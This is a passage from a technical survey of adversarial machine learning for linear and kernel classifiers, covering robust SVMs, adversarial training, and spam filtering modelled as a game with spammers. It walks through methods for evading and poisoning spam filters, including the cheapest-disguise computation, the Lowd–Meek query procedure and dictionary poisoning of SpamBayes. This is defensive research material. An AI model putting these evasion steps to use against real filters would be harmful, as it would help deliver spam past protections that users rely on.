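The proof starts from the fact that a disturbance of length r lowers a signed score by at most r‖w‖₂, and so raises the hinge loss by at most that amount. The disturbances have total length at most c, so the total loss can rise by at most c‖w‖₂. Since the classes overlap, every boundary misclassifies at least one example. That example is already on the sloping part of the hinge loss, so a disturbance of length c applied to it alone can raise the total loss by exactly c‖w‖₂.

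For example, if three inputs have signed scores of 3, 0.5 and −1 and ‖w‖₂ is 5, the hinge losses are 0, 0.5 and 2, a total of 2.5. With a shared budget of c = 0.2, the opponent can raise the total to 3.5 by disturbing the third input. Disturbing the first would not change the total, because its score would fall only from 3 to 2. If the opponent could disturb each input by 0.2, the losses would be 0, 1.5 and 3, a total of 4.5.

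An attacker at test time has a separate budget for each example, since altering one spam message does not use up the budget for the next. Training an ordinary SVM protects against a much weaker opponent, who must split one budget across the whole training set. With 10,000 training examples, even a budget of c = 100 comes to only 0.01 per example if the opponent spreads it evenly. The equivalence therefore doesn't guarantee that an SVM is robust to evasion by perturbations of any useful size.

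Xu and colleagues preferred the shared budget because they were mainly interested in ordinary noise, which rarely disturbs every example in the most harmful way at once. Earlier robust classifiers, including a 2006 method designed to handle missing features, had given each example its own budget, which Xu and colleagues considered too pessimistic. They cite experiments in which an ordinary regularised classifier often did better than one of these robust classifiers under neutral noise.

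They also used the equivalence to explain why SVMs generalise. Given enough data, almost every test example has a training example of the same class within a distance c, so the test set is a slightly perturbed copy of the training set, and the robust formula bounds the test loss. The proof divides the input space into small cells and needs enough data to fill them. For images with 784 pixels and c = 1, the cells have sides of 1/28, and there are 28⁷⁸⁴ of them for each class. The argument shows that SVMs succeed with enough data, but it can't explain their success with a few thousand images.

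### Adversarial training of linear models

The per-example version returned in 2014, when neural network researchers studied the simplest case of adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a linear classifier with the logistic loss to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of the test images, and 99 per cent after they changed every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction increased the loss.

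For a linear model, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε lowers every signed score by ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training therefore has an exact formula and needs no search:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\Big(1+e^{-y_if(x_i)+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\Big)$$

Replacing the logistic loss with the hinge loss turns this into an SVM in which every training point has its own box, except that points may now violate their constraints and incur a penalty.

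The formula resembles ordinary training with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the penalty here is inside the loss, so its effect fades once the classifier is confident enough. With w = (3, 4), a signed score of 10 and ε = 1, the worst perturbation lowers the score to 3, and the loss is about 0.05. A penalty of ε‖w‖₁ outside the loss would add 7, however high the score was.

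They found that the difference grows with more classes and more layers. A single perturbation usually cannot have its largest possible effect on every class's output at once, but penalising the weights amounts to assuming that it can. In their experiments with a neural network on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. An ℓ1 penalty on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, and the network's training error stayed above 5 per cent.

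Because the worst perturbation of a linear model is known exactly, theorists can also prove that adversarial training works for it. Zou and colleagues allowed some labels to be wrong and compared the trained classifier with the best that any linear classifier could achieve under attack. For ℓ2 perturbations and a standard loss, the trained classifier's error under attack is at most on the order of the square root of the best possible error, or roughly 10 per cent if the best possible is 1 per cent. With a loss that stops rising for badly misclassified examples, the error is at most proportional to the best possible. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the guarantees weaken as the number of features grows. The results assume that the inputs don't bunch up near any possible boundary, as with a normal distribution that has equal variance in all directions.

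### Neighbourhoods of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation generalises these methods by letting the opponent choose a probability distribution from a set. The MPM is an early example, but Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out that its set never shrinks to the true distribution, however much data the designer collects, because many distributions share the same mean and covariance. They instead use all distributions within some distance of the training data and reduce the distance as data accumulate.

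The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least effort needed to turn one into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Moving all the data by 0.2 takes an effort of 0.2, and so does moving a tenth of the data by 2. For a linear classifier with the hinge or logistic loss, and an opponent who can't change labels, the worst average loss within a distance ρ of the training data is the ordinary average loss plus ρ‖w‖. Regularised SVMs and regularised logistic regression are therefore both special cases of minimising this worst average loss.

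Unlike Xu and colleagues' theorem, this result does not require overlapping classes, because the opponent can move a tiny share of the data a very long way. For example, if an input has a signed score of 3, with ‖w‖₂ = 5 and ρ = 0.2, moving the whole input by 0.2 leaves its hinge loss at zero. Moving a thousandth of its probability by 200 lowers the score of that part to −997, which adds 0.998 to the average loss, close to the maximum of ρ‖w‖₂ = 1. This opponent is therefore very different from an attacker who must keep every change small.

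If the set has to contain the true distribution and there are many features, ρ can shrink only very slowly as the amount of data grows. With 784 features, halving ρ could take 2⁷⁸⁵ times as much data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite a result by Blanchet and others that the best choice for large samples is a much smaller ρ, which halves each time the amount of data quadruples. The set may then leave out the true distribution.

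Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connect the shared and per-example budgets in a single family. They study linear regression with the squared error, where an exponent p sets how heavily the distance measure counts long moves. If rᵢ is the error on example i, the worst average loss is the largest value of

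$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|w\|_*\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^{\,p}\le\delta^p$$

Here tᵢ is the budget that the opponent gives to example i, and ‖w‖_* is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbations. As p goes to infinity, no budget can exceed δ, and the result is adversarial training. With p = 2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, the result is the square-root Lasso, an established method that penalises the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Below p = 2, the worst-case loss is infinite, because the squared error grows faster than the pth power of the distance an input moves.

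Suppose two examples have errors of 3 and 1, and δ and ‖w‖_* are both 1. When p is infinite, each example gets a budget of 1, and the worst average loss is (16 + 4)/2 = 10. When p = 2, the opponent does best with budgets of about 1.34 and 0.45, which raise the loss to 10.47. As in the classification example, an opponent who can divide a budget among examples concentrates it on those the model already gets wrong.

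Stefansson and colleagues proved that useful properties of the two extremes hold for every p from 2 upwards. With δ set appropriately, the error on the training inputs, measured against the true linear rule, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, and as fast as 1/n if only a few features matter and the data meet some further conditions. The designer can also choose δ without knowing how noisy the targets are.

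### Margins in feature space

The argument for the SVM relies on the score being linear in the input. With a kernel, the score is linear only in the features Φ(x), and the SVM maximises a margin measured in feature space.

A small example shows how much the two distances can differ. Suppose the input is a single number, with one negative training example at 1 and one positive example at 3. A linear SVM puts the boundary at 2, so each example can move by 1 before reaching it. With the kernel (xx′)¹⁰, the only feature is x¹⁰. The examples then have feature values of 1 and 59,049, and the SVM puts the boundary halfway between them, at 29,525. This boundary has the largest possible margin in feature space, but it corresponds to an input of about 2.8, so the positive example can move by only 0.2 before reaching it.

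Xu and colleagues proved a partial connection between the two. If a change in the input can move the features only a limited distance, then robustness in feature space implies robustness in input space. This holds for any continuous kernel on a bounded set of inputs, but how much protection it gives depends on the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/s²), changing the input by r moves its features by

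$$\sqrt{2-2e^{-r^2/s^2}}$$

A feature-space margin of 0.5 therefore guarantees protection against input changes of up to about 0.37s, so the guarantee shrinks with s even when the margin stays the same. The true tolerance may be larger. The Gaussian kernel also makes any set of distinct points separable, so the equivalence for overlapping classes no longer applies, and the regularised loss is only an upper bound on the worst case. In 2013, researchers evaded kernel SVMs with attacks that followed the gradient of the score.

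The last layer of a deep network is usually a linear classifier too, and the earlier layers compute its features. A wide margin at the last layer offers little protection if the earlier layers turn a small change in the image into a large change in the features. The margin can guarantee robustness to input changes only if that amplification is limited, such as by a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. These bounds are often very loose for deep networks. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, use the Lipschitz constant, B, to extend the SVM's approach to nonlinear classifiers. For input changes of size ξ, their training method penalises every example whose signed score is below 2Bξ, so it doesn't need to construct adversarial examples. They also prove that the number of training examples it needs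 grows no faster than for ordinary learning, apart from constant factors.

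## Spam filtering as a game between classifier and spammer

The robust classifiers in the previous section withstand any change whose norm stays within a limit, but a norm poorly describes what a spammer can do to a message. A spammer can easily add twenty words, and it doesn't matter if the reader notices them, but removing the product's name would defeat the purpose of the message. In 2004, researchers at the University of Washington modelled the spammer using the cost of each change and the value of a delivered message.

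### Word scores and early attempts to beat them

The standard learned spam filter of the time was naive Bayes. It counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and it assumes that within each class the words occur independently of one another. The logarithm of the odds that a message x is spam is then a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid x)}=\ln\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})}+\sum_i\ln\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

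In a naive Bayes filter, a word that occurs in 20 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of legitimate messages adds ln 20, or about 3.0, to a message's score. A word that occurs in 1 per cent of spam and 5 per cent of legitimate messages subtracts about 1.6. If half of all mail is spam and no other words matter, a message with both words scores about 1.4, so the odds are 4 to 1 that it is spam. Because the filter adds these word scores and blocks messages whose total is above a threshold, naive Bayes is a linear classifier, like the basic SVM.

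The programmer Paul Graham (2003) wrote in *So Far, So Good* that there are only two ways to get past a filter that scores words: adding words with good scores and using fewer words with bad ones. Spammers were trying both, but his own filter was still more than 99.7 per cent effective. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* describes the second approach, in which spammers hid a word from the filter by misspelling it, as in "V1agra", or by putting spaces between its letters.

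In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes two attacks he demonstrated at an MIT conference in January 2004 against POPFile, a spam filter he had written. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04 per cent of the altered messages got through. In the second, each message also contained a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone has opened the message. He used this feedback to train a second filter on the random words in the messages that got through. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter.

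The second attack worked but was impractical. POPFile learned from each user's own mail, so words that worked for one user might not work for another. A post on a Python mailing list, *spam classification breaker*, suggests that "Berkshire" and "Marriott" helped because Graham-Cumming may have stayed at a Marriott in Berkshire for a conference. At 10,000 messages per person, tuning the words for a million people would take ten billion messages. Users could also stop the attack by turning off remote images.

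Attacks in which the spammer got no feedback from the filter had mixed results. Greg Wittel and Felix Wu reported in 2004 that adding 50 common English words to a message was enough to get it past the SpamBayes filter, but that neither common nor random words worked against the CRM-114 filter. Critics objected that the test messages lacked most of the header information that real filters use.

### What each side gains and pays

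Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this contest into a game with two players. The spammer pays a cost Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) to change feature i of a message from xᵢ to xᵢ′, and the costs add up over features. The filter may also pay to measure a feature. For spam that cost is negligible, but it could matter in fields such as counter-terrorism. Each player also receives a utility that depends on the outcome. The experiments used these values:

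| | Spam blocked | Spam delivered | Legitimate mail blocked | Legitimate mail delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter | 1 | −1 | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 1 |

The filter's utilities determine its threshold for blocking a message. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, blocking has the higher expected utility only if the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 85 per cent. Penalties of 100 and 1,000 raise this to about 98 and 99.8 per cent.

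The spammer's costs and the value of delivery define a perturbation set, which contains every version of a message that the spammer can produce for less than 20, however strange it looks. If adding a word costs 1, the spammer can attach a list of unrelated words to an advertisement. This adversary also has a purpose, unlike Kearns and Li's, which may corrupt examples in any way. The spammer alters only spam, leaves alone messages that would get through anyway, and gives up when a disguise costs more than delivery is worth.

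### The cheapest disguise

Suppose a message scores above the threshold by an amount that Dalvi and colleagues call the gap. Let gᵢ,ᵥ be the number of points that the message loses if the spammer changes feature i to the value v, and let zᵢ,ᵥ be 1 if the spammer makes that change and 0 otherwise. The cheapest successful disguise solves

$$\min_z\ \sum_{i,v}W_i(x_i,v)\,z_{i,v}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i,v}g_{i,v}\,z_{i,v}\ \ge\ \text{gap},\qquad \sum_v z_{i,v}\le 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

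The last condition prevents the spammer from giving one feature two new values. The spammer's problem is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. It is NP-hard because it includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag.

If the scores are rounded to a fixed number of decimal places, dynamic programming solves it quickly. Write M(i, w) for the lowest cost of removing w points using only the first i features. Then

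$$M(i,w)=\min\Big\{M(i-1,w),\ \min_v\big[W_i(x_i,v)+M(i-1,\,w-g_{i,v})\big]\Big\}$$

The cost is zero when no points remain to be removed, and infinite when points remain but no features are left. For example, a message might have to lose 3 points, with three possible changes that would remove 2.0, 1.2 and 3.1 points at costs of 1, 1 and 3.

1. The first change removes only 2.0 points, so M(1, 3.0) is infinite.
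2. The second change removes 1.2 points and leaves 1.8, which the first change can cover at a cost of 1. So M(2, 3.0) = 1 + 1 = 2.
3. The third change would do the job alone, but at a cost of 3. So M(3, 3.0) is still 2.

The lowest-cost disguise uses the first two changes and costs 2. A spammer who gains 20 from delivery will use it, but one who gains only 1.5 will send the message unaltered. With scores rounded to tenths, the calculation needs at most 30 values of w for each feature, so with 1,000 possible changes it takes tens of thousands of steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for trying every combination. If all the changes cost the same, as when each added word costs 1, the spammer can simply add the most effective words first.

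### The filter's best reply

Game theorists normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists if, for every pair of messages, the spammer either can turn the first into the second at a fixed cost or can't do so at all. But finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message. In general, there are also too many strategies to search. Just ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible messages and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to label them. An equilibrium also assumes that the opponent plays optimally, and offers no guidance against one who doesn't.

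Dalvi and colleagues instead assumed a sequence of moves that they thought closer to practice. The filter learns from untampered mail, the spammer finds the cheapest disguises against it, and the filter then replies to those disguises. Write A(x) for the message that the spammer sends when the original is x. The probability of seeing x′ in the spam that arrives is

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

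The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would leave it unchanged. Legitimate senders don't disguise their messages, so the probabilities for legitimate messages stay the same, and the filter again chooses the label with the higher expected utility.

Suppose that half of all mail is spam, and that a message x′ makes up 2 in a million legitimate messages and 1 in a million spam messages. The ordinary filter delivers it. But if x′ is the easiest disguise for other spam messages that together make up 20 in a million, then x′ makes up 21 in a million of the spam that arrives. The odds that x′ is spam are now 10.5 to 1, so the new filter blocks it.

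There may be too many possible originals to check. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if x′ is the easiest disguise for a message, it is also the easiest for every message partway between that message and x′. The filter can therefore look for originals that differ from x′ in a single feature. Adding up their probabilities gives a lower bound on the contribution of disguised spam. This bound worked well in the experiments and took less than 5 milliseconds per message.

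### Results on two collections of mail

Dalvi and colleagues used two data sets. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Email-Data has 642 legitimate messages, about conferences and jobs, and 789 spam messages. They tested three kinds of disguise, in which the spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totaling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. The table gives the number of errors on Ling-Spam as spam delivered / legitimate mail blocked.

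| Disguise | Filter | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Added words | Ordinary | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Added words | Adversary-aware | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Added length | Ordinary | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Added length | Adversary-aware | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Synonyms | Ordinary | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
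| Synonyms | Adversary-aware | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

When spammers could add up to 20 words to a message, all of their spam got past the ordinary filter. The adversary-aware filter let through almost exactly as much spam as the ordinary filter had before the attack, so it countered the added words almost completely. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter. On Email-Data, where spam is more common, the attacks made the ordinary filter's average utility negative.

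The new filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages. It is based on the assumption that spammers will disguise any high-scoring message they can disguise easily enough, so it classifies such a message as legitimate if it arrives undisguised.

In a further experiment, both players kept adapting. After each round, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the filter's decisions and used it to compute the next disguises. When the spammer could only add words, the filter's utility kept alternating between two values. The words added in one round came to look suspicious, so the spammer dropped them in the next. They then looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to them.

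### When the spammer does something unexpected

These results depend on the spammer and the filter's designer knowing each other's costs and utilities. The spammer also knows every word score in the original filter, and the designer knows that the spammer will choose the lowest-cost disguise against those scores. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that complete knowledge is unlikely in practice, but thought each side could make a rough guess.

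The filter can fail badly if its guess about the spammer's behaviour is wrong. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues pointed out in *The security of machine learning* (2010) that if the spammer alters nothing, the adversary-aware filter makes errors that the ordinary one would have avoided. In the added-words experiment with a penalty of 10, the ordinary filter caught 387 of the 481 unaltered spam messages, and it was worthwhile for the spammer to disguise all 387. Under the formula for P_A, the adversary-aware filter therefore assigns each of the originals zero probability of appearing among incoming spam, and would deliver them all.

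The spammer can also get past the filter by making more changes than necessary. In the worked example, making all three changes lowers the message's score by 6.3 points, to 3.3 below the threshold. Undoing any one change would still leave it below the threshold. The filter detects only lowest-cost disguises, which never include an unnecessary change, so it delivers the message. The three changes cost the spammer 5 instead of 2, still far less than the 20 that delivery is worth.

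*Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) called the assumption of shared knowledge unrealistic for security and replaced it with probabilities. Its filter draws many plausible versions of the attacker's utilities and beliefs, finds the best attack for each, and estimates each attack's probability from how often it is best. The filter then weights each possible original message by the probability that the attacker would turn it into the message received. This makes the filter less vulnerable to spammers who don't disguise their messages. Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 that a message is spam, and the filter estimates a 90% chance that a spammer would have disguised it. The remaining 10% chance that a spammer would send it undisguised lowers the odds to 10 to 1, so the filter still blocks it.

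### An opponent who can only ask

Spammers rarely know a filter's word scores, but they can open an account that uses the filter, send it messages and see which ones arrive. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how much a spammer can achieve this way. Their spammer knows which features the filter uses but not their weights, and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers. The spammer also has an ideal message, such as the best sales pitch, and each departure from it carries a penalty. Among the messages that the filter delivers, the spammer wants to find the one with the lowest penalty.

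Lowd and Meek call this adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). A class of filters is ACRE learnable if some method always finds a lowest-cost delivered message using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the lengths of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages. It is ACRE k-learnable if the method finds a delivered message whose cost is at most k times the minimum. The opponent may need to learn only a small part of the filter's boundary, whereas a PAC learner must predict how the filter labels typical messages. The definition of ACRE learnability also does not involve a distribution of messages.

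For a linear classifier with continuous features, the opponent can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost, for any ε above zero. The cost here is a weighted sum of the absolute changes, so it is best to change only the feature with the highest weight relative to its cost, much as with the ℓ1 limit in the previous section. The opponent finds the best feature as follows:

1. Starting from the blocked message, replace its features one at a time with those of the delivered message. The replacement that reverses the filter's answer reveals a feature with a nonzero weight.
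2. Adjust this feature by repeated halving until the message lies almost exactly on the boundary, then move the feature one unit further.
3. For every other feature, find how far it must move to reverse the answer. The shorter the distance, the larger the weight.
4. In the ideal message, change the feature with the highest weight relative to its cost until the filter delivers the message.

Yes-or-no features are harder for the opponent because each can be changed only once and several changes are usually needed. Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a given feature can ever affect the answer is NP-complete. If all changes are equally undesirable, the opponent can still find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The method starts from the delivered message and compares it with the ideal one. It then tries to undo one of the changes between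 them, or to replace two with a single new one, and keeps any version that the filter still delivers. It stops when no such step works.

The factor of two comes from the replacement step. Suppose another disguise needed fewer than half as many changes. Leaving aside the changes the two disguises share, the best change in the shorter one would have to lower the spam score by more than the two weakest changes in the longer one combined. The method could then have replaced those two changes with that one, so it would not have stopped.

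Some filters resist any method of this kind. If a filter blocks everything except two particular messages and the opponent knows only one of them, finding the other may take an exponential number of guesses.

Lowd and Meek tested the method for yes-or-no features on two linear filters, naive Bayes and a maximum entropy model, which sets its word weights jointly instead of counting each word separately. Both filters were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could change only ordinary English words and words already in the two starting messages. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

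| Available words | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost relative to cheapest | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
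| 1,000 at random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

No disguise needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, while the guarantee allowed up to twice the minimum. The table leaves out runs that failed at the start because no change to the body of the message reversed the filter's classification. These made up 16.3 per cent of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6 per cent against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought that a spammer could usually succeed by choosing a different pair of starting messages.

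The smaller query counts are close to the 10,000 messages in Graham-Cumming's demonstration, but the attack is much more attractive if one filter protects many people, because the spammer can send 10,000 messages to a single test account and then use the result on everyone else. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) describe a trade-off in which a filter trained on mail from many users has more data to learn from, but its decisions are harder to keep secret than those of a personal filter.

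A defender can also retrain the filter regularly, so that what the spammer knows about it goes out of date. Lowd and Meek left open whether disguised spam would still get past a regularly retrained filter. Graham-Cumming reports that, in a companion study, they found retraining effective against all the attacks they tried, even when some of the new training messages were poisoned.

### Sorting attacks by influence, damage and target

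By 2006 researchers had described many attacks on learning systems, and Barreno and colleagues proposed three questions that sort them into eight classes. An attack is either causative or exploratory, which is roughly the difference between poisoning and evasion. It violates integrity if it gets something harmful through, such as spam, and availability if it causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. Finally, it is either targeted at a particular message or indiscriminate.

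The 2010 paper narrowed availability violations mainly to blocking legitimate inputs and added examples for spam filters:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send harmless messages made from the words of a planned spam message, so that the filter learns to accept it | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
| Exploratory | Disguise spam with synonyms or altered headers | Send spam in the victim's name, so that bounced messages and angry replies flood the victim's inbox |

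The paper also describes each attack as a game. In an exploratory attack, the defender chooses a learning method and then the attacker chooses how to alter the test data. In a causative attack, the attacker can also alter the training data. The attacker therefore moves last, whereas Dalvi and colleagues' filter responds to disguises that the spammer designed for the previous filter. Barreno and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often something about the training data, following the custom in computer security of erring toward overestimating the attacker.

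They applied the classification to the spam filter SpamBayes. After training on about 1,000 messages, it correctly recognised 97 per cent of legitimate mail. When 1 per cent of the training messages were spam containing a whole English dictionary, this fell to 66 per cent. An idealised attack with every word the filter might meet reduced it to 4.6 per cent. As a defence, they trained the filter with and without each new message and rejected any message that made it noticeably worse at classifying known mail. This caught every dictionary message and brought recognition of legitimate mail back to 95 per cent, though training took about 100 times as long. The defence worked much less well against attacks meant to block one particular message, because these hardly affect other mail. The practical threat was small at the time. When an earlier version of the SpamBayes study appeared, Mason (2008),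 in *interesting paper*, commented that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks.

Poisoning can also require many messages. Graham-Cumming tried to weaken a filter by sending it spam messages that each contained one made-up word. Each one raised the filter's count of spam messages but not its count for any real word, so real spam words came to look rarer in spam than they were. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, or about 3,400 for each one delivered.

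Barreno and colleagues calculated the effort exactly for a simple detector that accepts any input within a distance R of the average of its past inputs, and then adds the accepted input to the average. An attacker can shift the average by repeatedly submitting inputs at the edge of the accepted region. After n inputs, the next one moves the average by at most R/(n + 1), so each step is smaller than the last. If the detector starts with N legitimate inputs, shifting the average by D times R takes at least

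$$N\,(e^{D}-1)$$

attack inputs. With N = 1,000, this is about 1,700 inputs for a shift of R and 19,000 for a shift of 3R. The calculation assumes that no more legitimate inputs arrive during the attack, which would make the attacker's task harder.

The current NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), still separates attacks on training from attacks on the deployed model, and still uses integrity and availability as attackers' goals. It adds privacy, which covers attempts to extract training data or the model itself, and, for generative AI, misuse, which covers getting around restrictions on harmful uses. Availability attacks now also include inputs designed to use up energy or slow a model down. The taxonomy no longer treats the distinction between targeted and indiscriminate attacks as a separate dimension, though targeted poisoning has its own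 category.

The NIST taxonomy replaces the choice between causative and exploratory with six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the training labels, the test data, the model or the source code, and the ability to query the model. One attack may need several of these. A backdoor, for example, usually requires control of both training and test data.

The taxonomy now has a separate dimension for the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, and a black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to send queries. Grey-box attackers fall between the two. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer has white-box knowledge of the original filter. Lowd and Meek's attacker depends on queries but also knows which features the filter uses, which counts as grey-box knowledge. The taxonomy has no dimension for the attacker's costs, which determine what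 both attackers do.

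## Training against the worst deletion of features

Dalvi and colleagues designed their filter for one disguise, the one that took the spammer the least effort, and a spammer who chose another could get past it. Two years later, in *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained a classifier to withstand the removal of any set of up to K features from each input. Their method is the closest in form to adversarial training among the early methods, because it computes the loss on each training example after the most harmful allowed removal.

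Features can disappear even when no opponent removes them. *FeatureBoost* (2000), an earlier paper on the same problem, gives the example of a neural network that learns to steer a car by the edges of the road. It never learns to use the painted stripes, which could have guided it when the edges disappear in a tunnel. A camera may lose a few pixels, or a word such as "hurricane" may indicate spam one month and be gone the next. Because a designer can't know in advance which features will disappear, and may misjudge how likely each is to do so, Globerson and Roweis prepared for the worst case.

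### The K largest contributions

In a linear classifier, feature j contributes y wⱼxⱼ to the signed score. Deleting the feature sets xⱼ to zero and removes its contribution. The opponent does the most harm by deleting the K features with the largest positive contributions. If s is the sum of those contributions, the worst-case hinge loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ 1-y\,w\cdot x+s\big)$$

Suppose two classifiers both give an input a signed score of 3.2. The features contribute 2.0, 0.9, 0.6 and −0.3 in the first classifier, and 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 in the second. If K = 1, the worst deletion lowers the scores to 1.2 and 2.2, and neither classifier has a loss because both scores are still above 1. If K = 2, the scores fall to 0.3 and 1.3, and the first classifier, which relies more on a single feature, has a loss of 0.7. Robust training therefore spreads weight over many features.

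The opponent can delete features that an input contains but can't add new ones. The perturbation set therefore excludes padding spam with innocent words, the attack that defeated the ordinary filter in Dalvi and colleagues' experiments.

For any fixed choice of deletions, the loss is a convex function of the weights, and the largest of several convex functions is also convex. The training problem therefore has no false minima, but 784 pixels and K = 50 allow more than 10⁷⁹ choices. Globerson and Roweis avoided listing them by rewriting s. If cⱼ is the contribution of feature j, the sum of the K largest contributions equals

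$$\min_{z,v}\ Kz+\sum_j v_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad z+v_j\ge c_j,\ \ v_j\ge 0\ \text{ for every } j$$

For the contributions 2.0, 0.9, 0.6 and −0.3 with K = 2, the minimum is reached at z = 0.9 and v₁ = 1.1, which gives 2 × 0.9 + 1.1 = 2.9, the sum of the two largest contributions. Training is also a minimisation, so the two combine into a single quadratic program that standard software can solve. The program has a variable for every feature of every training example, or 47 million for the whole MNIST training set. Globerson and Roweis considered it practical to solve for around a thousand examples with a thousand features each.

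They also considered an opponent who must delete the same K features from every input, as happens when some of a camera's pixels fail. This opponent is weaker, but the problem is harder to solve because the most harmful set of features now depends on all the examples. They knew of no efficient method and could only try every set, of which there are 43 billion with 57 features and K = 10.

### Digits and spam

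For the digit experiments, Globerson and Roweis chose 12 pairs of digits that an ordinary SVM confused more than 5 per cent of the time. They trained on only 50 intact images of each digit, because most algorithms are likely to overfit with so little data, and deleted up to 150 pixels from each test image. The robust classifier's error rose more slowly than the SVM's as they deleted more pixels. However, they chose the pixels at random, so the experiment did not test resistance to an adversary. Random deletion does less harm than the worst case, which may be why the best K for telling 4s from 7s was only about 25 when 50 pixels were missing.

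The spam experiments used 50 training messages from each of two collections, one public and one from an author's own mailbox. On the mailbox data, the robust filter did better than the SVM until about 20 of the 185 word features were missing. With more missing, neither filter did better than labelling every message with the more common class. On the public data, the robust filter did better even when no features were deleted. Globerson and Roweis suggested that the mail might have changed over time, or that the SVM had overfitted.

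Despite that result, robust training may still reduce accuracy on intact inputs. Globerson and Roweis chose K separately for each level of deletion, using held-out data with the same number of features missing, so K could be small when few features were missing. Their experiments don't show how much accuracy on intact inputs would be lost if K were chosen for heavy deletion. Some loss is likely whenever one feature is much more informative than the rest, because robust training relies on it less than the clean data would justify.

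A large K can also make correct classification impossible. In Globerson and Roweis's display of the worst 50-pixel deletions, a 9 looks very much like a 7. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions of a successful attack: the classifier's answer on the altered input differs from its answer on the original, from the original's true label, or from the altered input's true label. Globerson and Roweis use the original's true label, so answering "7" for the altered 9 is an error. Under the third definition, answering "9" is an error if the picture has truly become a 7. The three definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original and the change is too small to alter the true label.

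### From deletions to other transformations

Teo, Globerson and colleagues extended the approach in *Convex Learning with Invariances* (2007) to any set of transformations for which a program can find the worst one, meaning the one that gives the largest loss. For a linear or kernel classifier, this largest loss is still convex, whether the transformations delete words or rotate images. Their method finds the worst transformation of each example under the current classifier, adds it to a list if it violates the margin by more than a small tolerance, retrains on the list and repeats.

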